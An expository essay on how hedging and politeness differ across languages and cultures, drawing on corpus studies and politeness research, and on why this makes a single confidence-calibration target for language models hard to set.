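# Cultural differences in hedging and the problem of a single calibration target for language models

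## What hedges do and what it means to calibrate them

Hedging is softening a claim with words such as "perhaps", "probably" or "I think". How much people hedge, and how they take other people's hedges, varies with their language and the community they grew up in. For a long time, the subject mainly concerned linguists, psychologists and teachers of academic writing. It now also concerns the developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they have to decide how sure a single model should sound when it answers people in many countries.

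Suppose someone asks how far it is to the next town. The answer could be "It is 50 miles," "I think it is 50 miles," or "It is definitely 50 miles." Two readers who both understand the English correctly may still judge these answers differently. One may assume that the person who gives the first answer knows the distance, and take "definitely" as bluster. The other may find the first answer careless and prefer "I think" because it sounds more honest.

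Teigen and Juanchich (2024), in *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, tested nearly this case on 317 people, about 93% of them native English speakers. In an invented town, Alfred says that the distance to one city is 50 miles. Bruno, speaking of another city, says either that he is certain it is 50 miles or that he is not certain. When Bruno said he was not certain, 94% of readers thought Alfred was more confident. Saying he was certain did not make Bruno seem more confident than Alfred, since 58% of readers chose Alfred and 42% chose Bruno, and a new sample split the same way. Bruno did benefit from admitting doubt when readers learned that both estimates were ten miles off. They rated the doubtful Bruno 5.3 for correctness on a seven-point scale and Alfred 2.3.

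A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a speaker's commitment to a claim, a booster is one that strengthens it, and a plain statement is a claim with neither. Some language model researchers call hedges "weakeners" and boosters "strengtheners". Readers do not always treat a plain statement as halfway between a hedged claim and a boosted one. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, note that people rely on a model's plain answers even more than on its boosted ones.

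### Where the terms come from

"Hedge" became a linguistic term through George Lakoff, who was interested in vagueness rather than modesty. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, described categories with blurred edges using Lotfi Zadeh's fuzzy set theory, in which a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1. By Lakoff's rough estimate, an American man of 5 feet 7 inches was "tall" to degree 0.3 and "very tall" to degree 0.1. Lakoff defined hedges as "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". For example, a penguin is "sort of" a bird, but a robin is not "sort of" a bird, because it is clearly one. The definition covers more than softening words, and Lakoff's list included "very", "really" and "especially", which later writers would more readily call boosters.

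Those later writers moved the idea from the thing described to the person describing it. Chen and Zhang (2016) trace this change in *An intercultural analysis of the use of hedging*. In 1982, Prince and colleagues, who studied talk among medical staff, separated approximators, which change the content of a claim ("about 50 miles"), from shields, which qualify only the speaker's commitment to it ("I think it is 50 miles"). In 1994, Salager-Meyer used a much broader definition that counted even "extremely difficult" as a hedge. In 1997, Crompton included only wording with which speakers explicitly qualify their commitment to the truth of what they say, and illustrated the grammatical forms with cautious assertions that the moon is made of cheese. Because researchers define hedges differently, totals from studies that use different definitions are not comparable.

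Much of the research that counts hedges concerns academic prose, where the linguist Ken Hyland has been the main influence. In *Boosting, hedging and the negotiation of academic knowledge* (1998), Hyland studied hedges and boosters together, using interviews and 56 research articles from eight disciplines to examine how academics negotiate what their colleagues will accept. In *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness* (2005), Hyland defined hedging as wording that marks either a lack of commitment to the truth of a claim or a desire not to express that commitment categorically. The second half of the definition includes writers who are quite sure of a claim but prefer not to state it flatly.

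According to Hyland, hedges serve the claim, the writer and the reader. A biologist who writes "X may cause Y" states the strength of the evidence precisely, gains some protection if the claim proves wrong, and leaves colleagues room to judge for themselves. Hyland adds that it is often impossible to attribute a given hedge to just one of these motives. He also found that hedging varies by discipline. His 56 articles, all in English, averaged 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words, but marketing had 20.0 and philosophy 18.5, against 9.6 in physics and 8.2 in electrical engineering. Because disciplines can differ more than twofold within one language, a difference of that size or smaller between two nationalities may reflect the kinds of text each group was writing.

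### Doubt and tact

A colleague who says "I think there is a mistake in the second table" may have only glanced at the table and suspect a mistake. In that case, "I think" is an epistemic hedge, which expresses how sure the speaker is. But the colleague may have checked the sums twice, know the mistake is there, and want to avoid embarrassing the table's author. "I think" is then a politeness hedge, which spares the listener or the speaker embarrassment or imposition, however certain the speaker is. The author has only the words and what he knows about the colleague to judge which kind of hedge it is.

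Politeness theory tries to explain why people soften claims they are sure of. The standard account is by the anthropologist Penelope Brown and the linguist Stephen Levinson, who based it on a detailed study of three unrelated languages in *Universals in language usage* (1978) and reissued it in expanded form as *Politeness* (1987). Its central concept is "face", the public self-image that everyone wants to keep. eLanguages' *Social interaction and face* gives the original wording for its two sides. Negative face is a person's want "that his actions be unimpeded by others". Positive face is the want that at least some other people find one's own wants desirable, or more loosely, the wish for approval. A request threatens negative face and a criticism threatens positive face, so speakers who have to make one look for ways to soften it, and hedging is an easy way to do so. Scholars dispute whether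 the account holds for all cultures, as Dimitrova-Galaczi explains in *Issues in the Definition and Conceptualization of Politeness*.

People can hear the same hedge as doubt or as tact, and they infer different probabilities depending on which they hear. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and likewise from deafness. The two conditions are about equally common there. For each condition, participants rated how well every percentage from 10 to 100 matched what the doctor meant, then said whether the doctor was unsure or was breaking the news tactfully. Tact was chosen by 17% for insomnia and 60% for deafness. For deafness, the best-fitting probability averaged 55% among those who heard doubt and 74% among those who heard tact. Among the 295 people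 who heard doubt in both announcements, the averages for the two conditions were nearly equal, at 57% and 56%. The greater severity of deafness therefore led more people to hear tact, but did not by itself raise the probability they inferred.

It is less clear how often speakers use probability words in this way. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite Youmans, who counted such words in American English speech and attributed 39% of them to managing face. In an earlier paper, *Communicating likelihood and managing face* (2005), they had argued that people will call a criticism probable even when they know it is certain. But *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* points out that most of the experiments have tested hearers, and an experiment with speakers did not find this use of hedges. In *Politeness and the communication of uncertainty* (2023), participants who had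 to break bad news cushioned it with other signals of reluctance instead of explicit hedges, and the cushioning did not change how a second group understood the message. Hearers may read more tact into "possibly" than speakers intend.

Directness is how openly the wording states what the speaker means or wants, and people often confuse it with hedging. "I think you should rewrite the second chapter" is hedged, but the request is direct. "It is cold in here" contains no hedge, yet it is an indirect way to ask someone to shut the window. The anthropologist Edward Hall's contrast between high-context and low-context communication concerns directness more than hedging. In high-context communication, people leave much of the meaning to what they already share, such as the setting and their relationship, while in low-context communication they put it into words. Writers on culture often place whole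 countries on this scale, but we cannot tell from a country's place on it alone how much its people hedge, since someone who relies on context may hedge constantly or simply say less.

### Calibration, for the speaker and for the reader

A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a forecaster makes 100 claims with 70% confidence in each, about 70 should turn out true. If only 50 do, the forecaster is overconfident, and if 90 do, underconfident. Formally, calibration requires that P(true | stated confidence = p) = p for every p the speaker uses. A model that gets 70% of all questions right could attach "70% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but those labels wouldn't help users decide which answers to check.

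Numerical confidence can be checked against the speaker's record alone, but checking a word like "probably" also requires a reader to interpret it as a probability. Reader-side calibration is agreement between the probability a reader takes from the wording and how often the claims are right. Suppose a model attaches "probably" to 100 claims and 70 of them are true. The wording and the record are the same for every reader, but only a reader who takes "probably" to mean about 70% is well informed. A reader who takes it to mean 55% will double-check answers that deserved more trust, and one who takes it to mean 85% will find the claims wrong more often than she expects.

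The French patients show that such gaps occur in practice. If "possibly deaf" had come true 55 times in 100, the patients who took "possibly" as doubt would have been about right on average, while the estimates of those who took it as tact would have been about 19 points too high. No single true frequency would make both groups right. Making the doctor better calibrated would not help either, because the doctor's estimate is not the source of the error.

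Rathi and colleagues look beyond the reader's estimate to the reader's behaviour. In their view, a model should express confidence in a way that leads to the right amount of reliance, meaning a user's decision to act on an answer without checking it. Reliance also depends on the audience, and not only on how they interpret a phrase, because two people who both take it to mean 70% may still accept different levels of risk. A calibration target, the standard of expressed confidence that developers train a model towards or judge it against, can thus refer to the model's record, the reader's estimate or the reader's behaviour, and a model can meet it in one of these senses while missing it in the others.

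### How raters' choices become a model's manner

Developers can write instructions about how sure a model should sound, but much of its manner comes from the choices of people who rate its answers. Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The records of these choices are preference data. On them the developers train a reward model, a second program that takes in a question and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the scores until the answers that raters chose tend to come out above the ones they rejected; in the usual formulation, the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater will pick one answer over the other. The developers then let the language model produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. (Some methods skip the separate reward model and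 train on the choices directly.)

If raters tend to pick "It is 50 miles" over "I think it is 50 miles", the plain version scores higher and the trained model hedges less, even on distances it gets wrong. This can happen without anyone intending it. Raters who cannot check the distance have little to judge by except the wording, so they may rate an answer as better because they prefer its phrasing. Rathi and colleagues repeat a suggestion from earlier work that English-language models are overconfident partly because users prefer answers that sound certain, and possibly also because the text on which developers first train the models contains so many forum posts. The influence of raters' preferences is a conjecture, though the mechanism is simple. It also means that how much a model hedges depends on who the raters were and, where their preferences conflict, on how many held each one.

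### Language, nationality and culture

"Cultural differences" in hedging can mean differences of language, nationality or culture, and people who share one of these may not share the others. Culture, the loosest of the three terms, means the habits and expectations that people pick up from those around them, including a sense of when a flat assertion is rude. People speak French in Toulouse, Montreal and Dakar, and Swiss citizens have different mother tongues. Hyland's philosophers and engineers hedge very differently even when they write in the same language.

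Varying one of these factors does not necessarily vary the others, and some studies vary several at once. Chen and Zhang compared the conclusions of 30 articles by Chinese scholars with those of 30 by Anglophone scholars, all in English. They sorted the writers by nationality, native language and education together, and took the two sets of articles from different journals. Any differences could therefore come from the writers' native language, their schooling or the journals' editors. Rathi and colleagues, by contrast, gave the same bilingual people 30 trivia questions in English and 30 in another language, which holds nationality and upbringing fixed while the language changes. This does not fully isolate the effect of language, because bilingual people may also switch expectations when they switch languages, or may read one of the two less well.

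This distinction matters to developers because a model can identify the language of a question from the question itself, but usually has much less evidence of where the reader grew up. If reactions to hedging depend on language, a model could adjust to them without any other information about the reader. If they depend on upbringing, it would have to infer the reader's background, and an Indian and a Scottish reader of the same English sentence might need different hedging.

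People disagree about hedges even within a single audience. English speakers split 58 to 42 over Alfred and Bruno, and French adults split 60 to 40 over a doctor's "possibly". Differences between audiences add to this disagreement, though they may be smaller. The remaining questions are whether audiences judge the same hedge so differently that one finds it evasive and another finds it proper, and, if so, whether any single calibration target can serve them all.

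## How often writers and speakers hedge in different languages

People learn how much hedging is normal largely from what they read and hear, so it helps to know whether the amount differs between languages. Linguists study this by counting the hedges in a corpus, a collection of texts or transcripts chosen for comparison. Most of these corpora consist of research articles, which are easy to collect and to match by subject. Many of the studies compare English with Chinese. They usually find fewer hedges in Chinese research articles than in English ones, even though people often describe Chinese as an indirect language.

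### How linguists count hedges

Comparing hedging across languages or groups of writers requires texts that are otherwise as similar as possible. Chen and Zhang, for example, compared conclusion sections published from 2009 to 2011 in two applied linguistics journals with similar length limits and review procedures. They also checked the authors' backgrounds, sometimes by email or telephone.

Next, the researchers list words and phrases that can hedge, such as "may", "seem" and "perhaps", and check each occurrence in context, because none of them is always a hedge. Yao and Sun (2025), in *Hedging use in Spanish academic writing*, applied two tests. They removed the word to see whether the claim became firmer, and replaced it with a clear hedge such as "it is possible that" to see whether the meaning survived. The Spanish verb *poder* ("can") fails both tests in "you can start whenever you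 want", where it gives permission, and passes both in "the results could indicate". Chen and Zhang excluded "I think" from a sentence about language learners who overuse "I think", because its author was discussing the phrase, not using it to hedge.

Two people usually code some or all of the texts separately and compare their results. Chen and Zhang agreed on about 86% of cases in the first round and 97.3% in the second, then dropped some cases they still could not settle. As a further check, Yao and Sun had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 200 of their hedges into types, and its labels matched theirs 94.5% of the time.

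Since texts differ in length, researchers divide the number of hedges by the number of words and multiply by 1,000 or 10,000. Chen and Zhang found 138 hedges in 9,876 words by Chinese authors, or 14.0 per 1,000, and 293 in 15,901 words by Anglophone authors, or 18.4 per 1,000. If both groups hedged at the same rate, a gap this large would occur by chance in about 7 of every 1,000 comparisons. However, that calculation treats every word as independent, and some authors hedge far more than others, so a few of them can raise the rate for a whole group. Among the 21 Spanish theses by Chinese students that Yao and Sun collected, one contained 21 hedges and another 203, although the longest thesis was less than three times the length of the shortest.

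### English and Chinese

*Hedging and boosting in abstracts of applied linguistics articles* (Hu and Cao, 2011) examined 649 abstracts from eight journals and found markedly more hedges in the English-medium journals than in the Chinese-medium ones. But the two kinds of journal differ in their authors and readers as well as their language. Cao's 2009 thesis on 597 abstracts, *Hedging and boosting in abstracts of academic articles*, had already separated some of these differences. The Chinese-medium journals printed English abstracts alongside the Chinese ones, so Cao could compare how the same group of linguists wrote in each language. They sounded committed and authoritative in both, while contributors to the English-medium journals were more tentative, so writing in English was not enough to make the first group tentative too.

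Yang's *Exploring linguistic and cultural variations in the use of hedges* (2013) makes a similar three-way comparison of scientific articles. Yao and Sun list it among the many studies that point to more hedging in English.

In *Correlated metadiscourse and metacognition in writing research articles*, Gai and Wang (2022) found a different pattern in 150 economics articles. British and American authors used 198 hedges per 10,000 words, Chinese authors writing in English used 166, and Chinese authors writing in Chinese used 71. The gap between the two Chinese groups was about three times the gap between the two groups writing in English. Chinese applied linguists who publish in both languages also hedge more in English.

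Authors may adapt their hedging to the journal and its readers more than to the language, which would explain why these results differ. Cao's Chinese linguists wrote their English abstracts for Chinese journals, whereas Gai and Wang took their English articles from international ones. This explanation is tentative, because writers may hedge differently in abstracts than in full articles.

Deng and He (2023) found the largest gap in *We may conclude that*, a study of 180 conclusions in each language from four disciplines, with 61.7 hedges per 10,000 English words and 8.9 per 10,000 Chinese characters. Chinese words in running text average roughly one and a half characters, so the Chinese rate would be near 13 per 10,000 words, and the gap would be between four- and fivefold instead of sevenfold. Gai and Wang give their Chinese rate as 71 per 10,000 "words" but don't explain how they separated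 words in text written without spaces. If they counted characters, the rate would be about 106 per 10,000 words, still well below the 166 for Chinese authors who wrote in English.

More recent counts have gone the other way. Xie, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *A corpus-based comparison of stance markers in materials science research article abstracts*, compared 501 English abstracts by native speakers of Chinese with 501 by native speakers of English, and the Chinese speakers hedged more. *Author stance and engagement in research articles on educational equity* reports the same direction for Chinese and Australian authors. The rates per 1,000 words for authors writing in English are:

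| Source | Texts | Chinese authors | English-speaking authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhang | Applied linguistics, conclusions | 14.0 | 18.4 |
| Gai and Wang | Economics, whole articles | 16.6 | 19.8 |
| Xie and colleagues | Materials science, abstracts | 9.7 | 7.0 |
| *Author stance and engagement in research articles on educational equity* | Educational equity, articles | 6.1 | 3.4 |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because the word lists, disciplines and parts of the article differ between rows. *A corpus-based analysis of hedges and boosters in English academic articles* (Takimoto, 2015) found, as Hyland did, many hedges in philosophy and few in the natural sciences. But a simple split between the sciences and the humanities does not explain why the direction of the difference reverses, because educational equity is no closer to materials science than applied linguistics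 is. Journal rank does not explain it either, at least in materials science, where Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in journals of every rank. The abstracts they studied date from 2023 to 2025, so some of the hedges may come from chatbots used to polish the English.

In the articles on educational equity, the Chinese authors also used more boosters than the Australians, at 2.4 per 1,000 words against 1.1. They expressed both certainty and doubt more often, so we cannot call them more tentative based on their hedges alone.

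There is less evidence on speech, and it concerns academic talk. *A contrastive study of hedging in English and Chinese academic spoken discourse* (2025) compares native English speakers, native Mandarin speakers, and people using English as a lingua franca, a shared language between people with different mother tongues. The lingua franca speakers hedged most often but used a narrower range of hedges. Mandarin speakers preferred speaker-oriented hedges, while native English speakers preferred audience-oriented ones.

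*Bridging corpus diagnostics and EAP pedagogy* compares Chinese scholars speaking English with a reference corpus of academic speech, and covers only verbs that can hedge. The Chinese scholars used 3,592 of these verbs per million words, against 3,823 in the reference corpus. This small shortfall comes entirely from "think", which they used 1,247 times per million words, against 2,803. Without "think", they used more than twice as many hedging verbs, 2,345 against 1,020. But "see" made up 1,027 of theirs, and a stricter analyst might not count it as a hedge. Whether Chinese scholars hedge less in speech therefore depends on whether "think" and "see" are counted.

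### Why Chinese articles contain fewer hedges

The low hedge counts for articles in Chinese seem puzzling partly because people confuse hedging with indirectness. They also forget that someone who turns down an invitation indirectly can still report an experiment quite bluntly.

Genre therefore explains some of the puzzle. Chinese is known for indirectness largely because of how people make requests, refuse and criticise when addressing a particular person, often someone they know. Research articles involve little of this. In other kinds of writing, the difference can be reversed. Xie and colleagues cite a comparison of chief executives' letters in which the Americans favoured boosters, while the Chinese balanced boosters with hedges.

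The Chinese totals may also be low because Chinese academic convention calls for tact but not for frequent signals of doubt. Deng and He found that English authors often hedged to draw an inference or soften a result, whereas the hedges in the Chinese conclusions mainly expressed politeness, humility and deference. One Chinese sociologist, for example, wrote that they would "not dare" to judge in haste. Counting epistemic and politeness hedges separately would test this explanation, but the counts would be hard to make reliable because one hedge can serve both purposes.

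Researchers often attribute the low counts to culture. Chen and Zhang suggest that Chinese traditions rooted in Confucianism and Taoism value facts and authority over debate, so scholars are expected to sound certain. This would explain their own result, but it would also lead us to expect few hedges from Chinese materials scientists, who hedged more than their English-speaking colleagues. Xie and colleagues also cite cultural traditions, along with disciplinary norms. If culture can explain both more hedging and less, neither count tests the explanation.

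The same trouble arises over a single construction. Chen and Zhang sorted hedges into types, and the only subtype that differed significantly was "I" or "we" with a verb such as "suggest", which appeared 20 times in the Anglophone conclusions and once in the Chinese ones. They attribute its rarity partly to collectivism, which discourages authors from putting themselves forward. Yao and Sun, however, found that Chinese students writing in Spanish used phrases such as "we think" and "in our opinion" more readily than native speakers did, and they attribute this to collectivism as well. (The difference in their overall category of personal doubt was not statistically significant.)

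Chen and Zhang also offer the more ordinary explanation that Chinese textbooks on academic English tell students to avoid the construction. One warns that "subjective expressions like 'I think' and 'I believe' are not good at all". Such advice would affect English without affecting Spanish. This explanation is also easier to check, since researchers could compare authors who learned from different textbooks.

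An author may also leave out "I suggest" from modesty. Gai and Wang cite the view that Chinese scholars avoid "I" because it claims too much authority. If so, their modesty lowers their hedge count and makes them look more assertive. Excluding "I suggest" and similar phrases from Chen and Zhang's totals narrows the gap to 13.9 against 17.2 per 1,000 words, so this construction accounts for some but not most of the difference.

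Word lists built for English could also produce low counts in Chinese. Deng and He started with English markers and looked for Chinese equivalents, which could miss Chinese hedges with no English counterpart. Gai and Wang reduced this risk by adding new items as they read. But in their corpus, nearly everything they counted was about half as common in Chinese as in the Chinese authors' English. Linking words such as "however" appeared 237 times per 10,000 words in English and 118 times in Chinese, while boosters appeared 108 times in English and 46 times in Chinese. Linking words have little to do with caution, which suggests a more general cause. Gai and Wang point out that Chinese can connect a run of clauses through a shared topic, with fewer connecting words. The way they counted words may also explain some of the difference.

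Comparing hedges with boosters avoids the problem of word length, because both counts come from the same text. In Gai and Wang's data, the British and American authors used 1.6 hedges for each booster, and the Chinese authors used 1.5 in either language. By this measure, the Chinese economists were hardly more assertive than the others. If the word counts are sound, their Chinese articles had more statements with neither hedges nor boosters.

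Deng and He's conclusions look much more lopsided, with 0.9 hedges per booster in English and 0.35 in Chinese. But Deng and He counted "can" and its Chinese equivalent *keyi* as boosters, while Chen and Zhang counted "can" as a hedge. This choice can greatly affect the results. In English articles by Indonesian researchers in the social sciences and humanities, for example, "can" alone makes up 31% of the roughly 104 hedges per 10,000 words.

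Poorly fitting word lists cannot explain why some Chinese authors hedge less when they write in English, but that difference is only 16% in Gai and Wang's articles and 24% in Chen and Zhang's conclusions. The gaps are much larger between texts in different languages, where the word lists, units and journals all change. International journals in some fields probably expect more hedging than Chinese ones, but the evidence that Chinese people are generally less inclined to hedge is weak.

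### Other languages, and what else can change the count

According to Yao and Sun, Clyne found in 1994 that German authors used far more hedges than English-speaking ones, despite German's reputation for directness. They did so in both German and English, so authors may carry their hedging habits into a second language.

Translators can also carry habits from one language into another. Kranich's *Contrastive Pragmatics and Translation* examines business communication and popular science in English and German, including words that express how likely something is. The two languages differed systematically. Translators largely adapted their texts to the new audience, but subtler habits of the original language remained. Kranich also considers whether translations might change the norms of the target language. If so, what German readers find normal may depend partly on how much they read in translation.

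The intended readers can affect hedging more than the author's mother tongue does. Donadio and Passariello (2022), in *Hedges and boosters in English and Italian medical research articles*, counted 7.9 hedges per 1,000 words in 29 English articles and 4.7 in 29 Italian ones. They attribute the higher English rate to the international audience, which they think makes authors more careful whatever their native language. In oncology, however, the Italian rate was slightly higher, at 6.6 against 6.1. Donadio and Passariello had used position papers from a medical association for the Italian oncology sample because there was no recognised Italian-language oncology journal, and this change of genre may have been enough to remove the difference.

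Experience may also affect how often writers hedge. *Cross-cultural differences in the use of rhetorical strategies in academic texts* (Kozubíková Šandová, 2020) compared Czech and Anglophone linguists writing in English. It counted what Hyland called strategic hedges, which are whole statements of reservation, such as admitting that a sample is small. Established Czech linguists used 12.1 per 10,000 words, and established Anglophone linguists used 11.7. Among master's students, the rates were 6.1 for Czech writers and 15.1 for Anglophone writers. A study of students alone would therefore have found a large cultural difference that was nearly absent among established linguists. The corpus contained only 34 texts, and strategic hedges made up about 15% of all the hedges in it.

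Kozubíková Šandová attributes the Anglophone students' many hedges to a lack of confidence, and the Czech students' few hedges to unfamiliarity with Anglophone conventions. Both explanations are reasonable, but inexperience can easily explain either result. Most studies of second-language writing have this problem, because an author who uses few hedges may prefer plain statements or may not know how to soften them.

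Hedges are also harder to count when they are part of a verb. In Spanish, a writer can hedge by changing a verb's ending. *Producirá confusión* means "it will produce confusion", and *produciría confusión* means "it would produce confusion", which is more tentative. A search for separate hedging words would miss the second phrase. Yao and Sun included the ending *-ría* and found that Chinese students underused it. Chinese verbs have no such endings, so these students had no equivalent habit to transfer. Counting hedges of all kinds, the Chinese students used 40 per 10,000 words in their master's theses, compared with 75 for native Spanish-speaking students and 58 for established Spanish scholars in research articles.

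In Japanese, hedges often come at the end of the sentence, as with *darō* ("probably") and *kamoshirenai* ("may"), so a list based on English adverbs and modal verbs would be a poor starting point for counting them. Even with a good list, a person has to check how each word is used. The Italian word *evidenza* ("evidence"), for example, is normally a booster, but Donadio and Passariello noticed that authors use it to hedge when they write that there is no evidence for something.

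### From counts to readers

Almost all of these figures come from scholars writing for other scholars, and even the spoken evidence comes from universities. The figures may not reflect how Chinese, Italian or Czech people talk in everyday life, because journal editors, reviewers and textbooks shape academic writing but not how a doctor speaks to a patient or a neighbour gives directions.

Frequency also doesn't show how readers interpret a hedge. Someone used to twenty hedges per 1,000 words may hardly notice another "may", while someone used to seven may take it as a real warning. Just as possibly, the first reader finds a plain statement careless and the second finds it normal. The French patients who took "possibly" as tact had read the word as many times as those who took it as doubt. Researchers have to ask people how they react, for instance by having them rate how polite or appropriate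 a sentence is.

Even if a developer could choose a hedging rate for each language based on its writers, matching that rate would not ensure that a model is calibrated, because the rate does not show which claims the writers hedge. Suppose a model makes 100 claims, 20 of which are false, and hedges exactly 20. The hedges help the reader if they fall on the false claims and mislead the reader if they fall on 20 true ones, yet the rate per 1,000 words may be the same in both cases. Counts of hedges in chatbots' answers have the same limitation unless the researchers also check which answers are right.

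## How directness and hedging are judged in different cultures

Researchers study how listeners judge hedged or indirect wording by describing the same situation to people from different cultures and asking what they would say, or how polite they find a given sentence. Most of this research concerns requests, because any request risks giving offence. People from different cultures disagree about when indirect wording is polite, but there is much less evidence about how they judge hedged statements of fact.

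### Questionnaires and ratings

In a discourse completion questionnaire, participants read a short description of a situation and supply what they would say next. Codreanu and Debu (2025), in *Politeness in Requests*, gave a simple version to ten Romanians. In it, a student comes to school without the reading notes the teacher asked for and needs a classmate's. Participants chose one of eight requests instead of writing their own. The options ranged from "Give me your lecture notes" to a hint that the student had taken no notes and did not want a bad mark. Seven of the ten participants chose "Could you give me your notes?"

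In a rating task, participants score or rank sentences that the researcher has written. In *Directness in Peninsular Spanish Requests*, Leimkuhler had native speakers and learners of Spanish separately judge the directness, politeness and acceptability of 25 requests. A request can rate high on one of these and low on another. For example, "Would you be so kind as to pass the salt?" is polite, but it may sound sarcastic between brothers.

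People may also say they would use a request that they don't consider the most polite. Two of the ten Romanians said they would use "I would like you to give me your notes", yet ranked it only fifth of the eight for politeness.

### Requests in several languages

The best-known comparison is the Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, whose results Shoshana Blum-Kulka, Juliane House and Gabriele Kasper published as a book in 1989. The project used discourse completion questionnaires to collect requests and apologies, two kinds of speech act (something people do by speaking). Indiana University says it covered speakers from seven countries, while another account lists eight languages and varieties: British and Australian English, German, Danish, Canadian French, Argentinian Spanish, Russian and Hebrew.

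The project sorted requests on a nine-step scale of directness, which *(In)directness of Requesting in Hindi* sets out in order. The first five steps are direct, because the wording itself shows that the speaker wants something done:

1. an order ("Give me your notes")
2. an announced request ("I'm asking you to give me your notes")
3. a hedged announcement ("I would like to ask you to give me your notes")
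4. a statement of obligation ("You'll have to give me your notes")
5. a statement of desire ("I would like you to give me your notes")

The next two steps are conventionally indirect requests, phrased as a suggestion ("How about giving me your notes?") or as a question about ability or willingness ("Could you give me your notes?"). Neither is literally a request for the notes, but people recognise both as requests. The last two steps are strong and mild hints, from which the listener has to work out that there is a request.

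In an early comparison from the project, requests in Australian English were less direct than those in American English, Hebrew, Canadian French or Argentinian Spanish. According to CARLA's *Australian English Requests*, a summary from a language research centre in Minnesota, about 90% of the Australian requests were either conventionally indirect or hints. Australians also used more softening words than speakers of Hebrew, French and Spanish, as in "I was wondering if you could possibly present your paper next week". CARLA warns that this does not make Australians more polite than the others. They may be using the normal form.

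Later work suggests a similar pattern in other languages. *Politeness and in-directness across cultures* (Ogiermann, 2009) reports that direct requests play a central role in Polish and Russian, while conventionally indirect requests are the most frequent type in English and German. *Realisation of requests and criticisms in Polish and British English* (Chalupnik, 2011) adds Spanish, Greek and Hebrew to the languages whose speakers make direct requests more often than English speakers do. English speakers may be the unusual ones, and a researcher who treats their habits as neutral will judge speakers of almost every other language to be direct.

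### Why hints are not the most polite requests

Linguists had often assumed that less direct requests are more polite. Blum-Kulka, in *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests* (1987), tested this by having Hebrew and English speakers judge requests for directness and for politeness separately. They read a description of a situation and compared several ways of making a request in it.

On the directness scale, where higher scores meant less direct, conventional requests such as "Could you...?" averaged 3.0 in Hebrew and 2.7 in English, while hints averaged 7.1 and 6.4. Both groups therefore placed conventional requests much closer to the direct end than to the hints. The gap between the two kinds of request was about four points in both languages, so the groups largely agreed about which requests were direct.

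Convention probably explains why "Could you...?" seems so direct. In another of Blum-Kulka's experiments, half the participants said that "Can you open the window?", seen without context, could be either a question about ability or a request. When she added "please", everyone took it as a request. People who know a phrase well stop working through its literal meaning, and the same may happen with hedges.

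Both groups rated conventional requests as the most polite, ahead of hints. Blum-Kulka argues that a polite speaker has to avoid both pressing the listener and making the listener guess. A conventional request such as "Could you...?" avoids both, because it leaves room to refuse and is easy to understand. A hint leaves even more room to refuse but takes more effort to interpret.

The groups differed over how polite the hints were. Codreanu and Debu compared Blum-Kulka's rankings with those of nine of their Romanian participants, leaving out a tenth who ranked the hint first. In the table, 1 is the most polite:

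| Type of request | English | Hebrew | Romanian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question ("Could you...?") | 1 | 1 | 1–2 |
| Hedged announcement ("I would like to ask you to...") | 4 | 2 | 1–2 |
| Hint | 2–3 | 4–5 | 3–4 |

The English speakers ranked hints above the hedged announcement. The Hebrew speakers ranked the hedged announcement, which is both softened and clear, second, and put hints, which leave the listener to guess, lower. A difference of two or three places is weak evidence, especially since the Romanians ranked only eight types of request, but it suggests that the Israelis had no particular dislike of softening, despite their reputation for bluntness.

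Blum-Kulka connects this with *dugri*, the Hebrew term for straight talk, which Israelis associate with sincerity and solidarity. An Israeli may therefore take less offence at a blunt remark and see less merit in a hint. The weaker version of Blum-Kulka's argument is that cultures differ in how much clarity matters to politeness, and the stronger version is that sparing listeners the work of interpretation is part of politeness everywhere. Her results fit both, since the two groups agreed on which form was most polite but not on how much less polite hints were.

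Researchers later extended the comparison to Korean and found that hints and suggestions were not reliably polite. Koreans considered announced requests and statements of desire direct but polite, whereas the nine Romanians ranked them seventh and fifth out of eight. This may be partly because Korean verb endings mark respect, so a speaker can state a request openly without sounding curt. An English translation drops these endings, so the request sounds blunter than it does in Korean.

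In a 1992 comparison, Holtgraves and Yang found that the other person's relative status affected Koreans' politeness more than Americans'. A Korean may thus find the same softened request proper from an employee but odd from a manager. This finding is hard to apply to a chatbot because people may regard it as an expert, an assistant or a piece of equipment.

### The dispute over universal politeness

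Brown and Levinson's theory of face, the public self-image that people want to protect, includes a general account of how speakers choose their wording. In simplified form, the seriousness of a threat to face is

W = D + P + R

where D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in that culture. Asking your sister for a lift to the station gives a low W, and asking a new manager gives a high one. As W rises, speakers move from saying the thing baldly to softening it with friendliness, then to softening it with deference and hedges, then to hinting, and finally to saying nothing. Cultures can assign different values to D, P and R, but Brown and Levinson hold that people everywhere have face to protect and choose rationally among these strategies.

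Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide objected that Brown and Levinson's politeness theory describes Western individuals better than it describes Japanese speakers. The theory relies heavily on negative face, the wish to act without interference, but Matsumoto and Ide argued that Japanese speakers are more concerned with their position in a group and their acceptance by its members. Ide also argued that much Japanese politeness comes from *wakimae*, or "discernment", a sense of what a speaker's place in the situation requires. In these cases, speakers use honorific forms because convention calls for them, not as a strategy.

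Their objection matters even for simple statements of fact. A Japanese speaker who tells a close friend that today is Saturday can end the sentence with the plain *da*, but would normally use the polite *desu* to a superior. The speaker has to choose an ending even though the sentence makes no request and breaks no bad news. The choice does not affect how certain the statement is, so a Japanese answer can be more polite without being more hedged. This is easy to miss if one thinks of politeness in terms of English phrases such as "perhaps" and "I'm afraid".

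Scholars of other languages raised similar objections. Gu and Mao argued that the theory's definition of negative face does not fit mainland China, and Nwoye argued that the Igbo of Nigeria care more about the group's image than the individual's.

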